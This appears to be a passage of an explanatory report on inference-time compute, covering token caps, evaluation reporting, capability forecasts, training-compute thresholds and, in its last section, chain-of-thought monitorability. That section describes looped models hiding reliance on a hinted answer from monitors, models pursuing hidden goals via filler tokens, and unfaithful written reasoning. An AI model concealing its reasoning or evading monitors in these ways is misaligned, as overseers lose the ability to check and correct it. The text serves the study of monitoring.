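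These models were tuned to follow instructions, and output length is harder to predict when a model reasons at length. *OUTLETS* (2026), which also predicts output length, compares two ordinary Llama models with a Qwen model that can write out its thinking, and describes the Qwen model as harder to predict because its responses are usually longer and more variable. The 2026 work improves on a single forecast made from the question, mainly by updating the estimate as the text grows, but the length is still uncertain at the start.

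### What a hard cap restores and costs

A hard cap stops any run that reaches a fixed number of steps or tokens. As in a fixed-depth network, no query can then exceed a known amount of computation, so the operator can plan for the worst case without predicting how long runs will take.

Capping the length of runs means that some stop before they have an answer. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning scored 72.2% using about 6,070 tokens per problem, but 53.5% with a limit of 1,024 tokens. The ordinary Phi-4 scored 78.9% with about 380 tokens, so on these problems a user who needs short runs would do better to choose Phi-4 than to cap Phi-4-reasoning.

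A very low token cap can leave no room for an answer. In an experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B had a cap of 256 tokens for thinking and answering together. It spent all 256 on thinking in every case, and its accuracy was 8.4%. The paper recommends using a separate set of questions to choose the cap, raising it until almost no responses reach it and the score stops changing, and publishing the share of responses that reached the cap along with the score.

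Capping a looped puzzle solver does less harm, because the output layer can decode a complete grid after any iteration. With the halting head on, lowering the Sudoku-Lite limit from 1,024 iterations to 256 cut the average computation by 59% and reduced accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. Lowering it again to 64 cut the remaining computation by 54% but reduced accuracy by another 3.6 points. Grids from capped runs look as complete as the others, so a user needs to know which runs the cap cut off.

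## What variable computation means for measuring capability

A model's score depends on how much computation it is allowed. With the same weights, an Equilibrium Reasoner solved 86.4% of Sudoku-Extreme with one run of 16 iterations and 99.8% with 512 times as much computation. A single percentage therefore describes a model at only one budget. The full description is a curve of score against budget, which METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, writes as s(x), where s is the score and x is the amount of tokens, time or money the model can use.

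Some curves of score against compute are nearly flat, and others are still rising at the largest budget tested. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gave six language models much larger inference budgets than usual on five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Larger budget, tokens | Average gain, points |
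|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (12 research-level problems) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |

The two software benchmarks look unresponsive partly because their usual token budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on them by about 25%.

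### What to report with a score

The cap affects models unequally. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) took responses that six models had written without a tight limit and calculated how accurate they would have been under various caps. The models' average response lengths ranged from 4,844 to 18,099 tokens. How much of its accuracy a model kept under a cap depended more on its usual response length than on its usual accuracy, so a low cap can favour a model that writes short responses over a more accurate one. These models weren't told about the caps. METR points out that a model that is told its budget may plan differently, so cutting off a long response may give a different accuracy from asking for a short one.

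A spending limit doesn't show how much a model spent, so a test should also report the average and worst-case cost. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), models with a limit of $50 per task used 64.7% of it on average, and the limit constrained at most 16.9% of any model's runs. Higher limits raised scores, but under any one limit, models scored lower on the tasks that used more tokens, presumably because those tasks were harder.

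Evaluators also have to report how many answers the model gave and which one they counted. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any answer submitted during it was right, but a user without an answer key can't tell which answer that is. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. The fall was largest on HealthBench, where models found good answers and then replaced them with worse ones.

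The last item is the rate of wrong stops, meaning how often a solver halts on a wrong answer. Suppose two solvers each get 880 of 1,000 puzzles right. The first halts on exactly those 880 and reaches the iteration cap on the other 120, while the second halts on all 1,000. Only the first solver's user can tell which answers to distrust.

Language models also stop at wrong answers. Without feedback, 98% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam ended because the model had submitted essentially the same answer at least three times in a row. Even with feedback, only about half of the runs ever found the right answer, so about half or more of the stops without feedback must have been at wrong answers.

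### Better updates, longer runs and more answers

A higher score can come from a better update, more iterations of the same update, or choosing among more answers. On Sudoku, training with random starts and noise improved the update and added 1.6 points, longer runs added 6.6, and choosing among 128 runs added 6.8. Only the first gain required new weights. This breakdown is rough because a better update can also make longer runs more useful, so the size of each gain depends on the order in which the changes are added.

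McFadyen and colleagues tested the third source in language models by splitting a fixed number of tokens among ten shorter runs. On Humanity's Last Exam, the share of questions with at least one right answer rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath it rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the six models did worse than with one long run. These figures assume that someone can always pick out the right answer. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) chooses among 21 models as well as repeated samples, but it warns that choosing after the fact is not a strategy anyone could deploy.

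When we compare models with equal numbers of weights, we can mistake the benefit of extra iterations for a better update. Ouro-2.6B applies its 48 layers four times, for 192 effective layers, so it does about four times as much computation per token as an ordinary 48-layer model of the same size. The looped model in Schwethelm and colleagues' example beats an ordinary model of equal size but would lose to one trained with the same amount of computation. Only a comparison at equal FLOPs shows which design uses computation better.

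### Capability without new weights

A model's measured capability can rise after training, because tokens become cheaper or someone finds a better way to run it. The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI found that no model could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

In results from March 2026 on other cybersecurity tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds 3 points, going from 50% to 80% takes about 1,000 times as many tokens, so further gains can become unaffordable even if the curve never levels off.

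Some failures remain however much computation a model uses. A looped network may have no correct attractor for a puzzle, or its state may be too small to hold the intermediate results. Language models can also run short of working memory, and when they summarise earlier work to save space, they can lose whatever the summary leaves out. A model may also lack the knowledge it needs, such as who won an election held after its training. Thinking longer won't supply that, though a search tool might.

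Extra computation also helps less when the model has no reliable signal of whether it is making progress. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, but 9.3 when they weren't. HealthBench's flat curve seems to reflect the same problem more than missing knowledge, because the models could often produce a good answer but had no reliable way to identify it. On a pass-or-fail version, the best of ten short runs passed 78% of the time, compared with 50% for one long run with the same total budget.

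### Forecasts that depend on the budget

Many forecasts extrapolate a model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. AISI estimates that the best models' horizon on narrow cybersecurity tasks, at 80% reliability, is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million.

Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so the token budget affects the trend as well as the level. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at the larger budget. AISI had earlier estimated, at the smaller budget, that horizons double every 4.7 months, or grow about 6-fold in a year. A trend 60% steeper would give about 17-fold growth.

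Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a ten-hour task should need more tokens than a one-hour task, just as it costs more to pay a person to do it. Higher token use on longer tasks therefore doesn't show that progress comes mainly from spending more on each unit of work. If the model's cost stays at the same fraction of the human cost, the length of tasks AI can complete can keep growing without AI becoming uneconomic. Gains from raising that fraction can't continue indefinitely, because the model eventually costs more than a person.

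AISI's data give some support to this distinction. The fewest tokens that any model needed for a task grew roughly as the time a human needs, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. A task that takes a human ten times as long therefore needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens, so a fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first. To forecast well, researchers need the horizon at several token budgets and the cost of having humans do the same tasks.

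### Rules based on training compute

Some AI rules use training compute to identify models that might be dangerous. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. A US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that neither places any obligation on computation after training.

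The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this gap could undermine the thresholds. His rule of thumb is that multiplying test-time compute by ten improves performance as much as multiplying training compute by about five (10^0.7). A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOPs and given 10,000 times the usual test-time compute would then perform like one trained with nearly 10²⁷. Counting test-time compute toward the threshold would be awkward, because the same model could be above it for one user and below it for another.

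Ord's main caveat is that many current methods reach plateaus that no amount of extra test-time compute can overcome, although labs were quickly finding ways to use more compute before reaching one. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) examined this in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, using a set of science questions. Models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens to match a score that models with the full amount reached with 111,300. That is about 14 times as many tokens, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, though the post gives 1.4. Both figures are close to Ord's exchange rate. But scores levelled off in every period, and models with more training compute did better at every token budget, so Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training thresholds are still useful.

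That evidence mostly comes from exam-style benchmarks and compares different models, not the same models at many budgets. The results are less reassuring for cyberattacks, one of the capabilities such rules are meant to catch. On two simulated networks, AISI found gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no plateau. In later tests on one of these networks, two of five models did level off.

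Rules based on training compute suit looped networks better than the networks' small size suggests, because training FLOPs include every repetition of a layer during training. The only iterations left out are those that users add later. Running more iterations than in training has improved the looped language models tested so far only a little, but it improves puzzle solvers a lot.

### Written reasoning and hidden iteration

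A capability score doesn't show how a model reached its answers, so evaluators also read its chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the ability to monitor this reasoning as a fragile opportunity for AI safety. Its argument relies on fixed depth. If a plan takes more sequential steps than one forward pass allows, an ordinary transformer has to write some intermediate results as text, where a monitor might see them.

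Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) made this precise in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through a readable step. Running more loops per token increases it. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose a version that developers can calculate before training, and want them to publish it. Among models with public weights, opaque serial depth has grown slowly.

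The question became practical in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The Stack noted that the model's documentation reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. Fortune (2026) described reports that the model uses recurrent depth, which worried safety researchers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and others at the company replied that the reports had caused undue alarm and that OpenAI had limited the looping. Pachocki is also a coauthor of the paper by Korbak and colleagues. OpenAI also says that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring.

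Looping may not be the main reason models get better at reasoning without written steps. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that some architectural changes improve this ability, but so does getting better at predicting text. They expect more capable models to be harder to monitor.

In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) varied the number of loops directly. They gave Ouro models questions along with the right answer, presented as the user's guess, and checked whether the written reasoning showed any reliance on it. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly with the guess and 40% without it, at least half of its successes depend on the guess. A monitor that flags 30% of the successes therefore scores 60%, which is 30% divided by 50%.

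When the smaller Ouro model was told to hide its use of the guess, going from four loops to eight cut this score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions. The score also fell on science and engineering questions but changed little on the other five tasks. Eight loops is twice the depth Ouro was trained for, so the result is less relevant to normal use. Looped models were not consistently harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth.

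Written reasoning can mislead even in models without loops. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that meaningless filler tokens helped Claude Opus 4.5 pursue a simple hidden goal alongside its main task. Fixed filler tokens give a model more parallel computation without more serial depth, so limiting opaque serial depth would not prevent this use of filler.

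A model's written reasoning can be useful to a monitor even when it is imperfect. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) finds that training can make the reasoning more informative, although it is unclear whether the improvement survives further training.

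Defenders of hidden iteration can point to other signals from settling networks, such as residuals and energies. A residual shows whether the state is still changing, but we can infer little about the output from it. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* and counted a token's state as settled if its last steps were less than a quarter the size of its first. Huginn's state settled for at least 98% of tokens, yet its preferred token changed about 1.5 times during the iterations. In six of the other models, 76–89% of answer tokens were final after one loop, even though the state kept changing. Harder mathematics problems barely affected either measure.

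An energy ranks answers but doesn't show how the model reached them. Suppose a model reaches the same diagnosis twice, once from the symptoms and once by copying the user's guess. If both runs end in the same state with the same query, their energies and residuals are identical. CRAM is easier to inspect because its energy is a table of costs that a person can read. A transformer that outputs a single energy has no such table.

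Researchers can also train probes to detect particular properties in hidden states. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes a probe that detected misaligned reasoning in a deliberately compromised model whose output looked harmless. But someone has to choose what a probe detects, whereas a person reading a chain of thought can notice a problem that nobody thought to test for.
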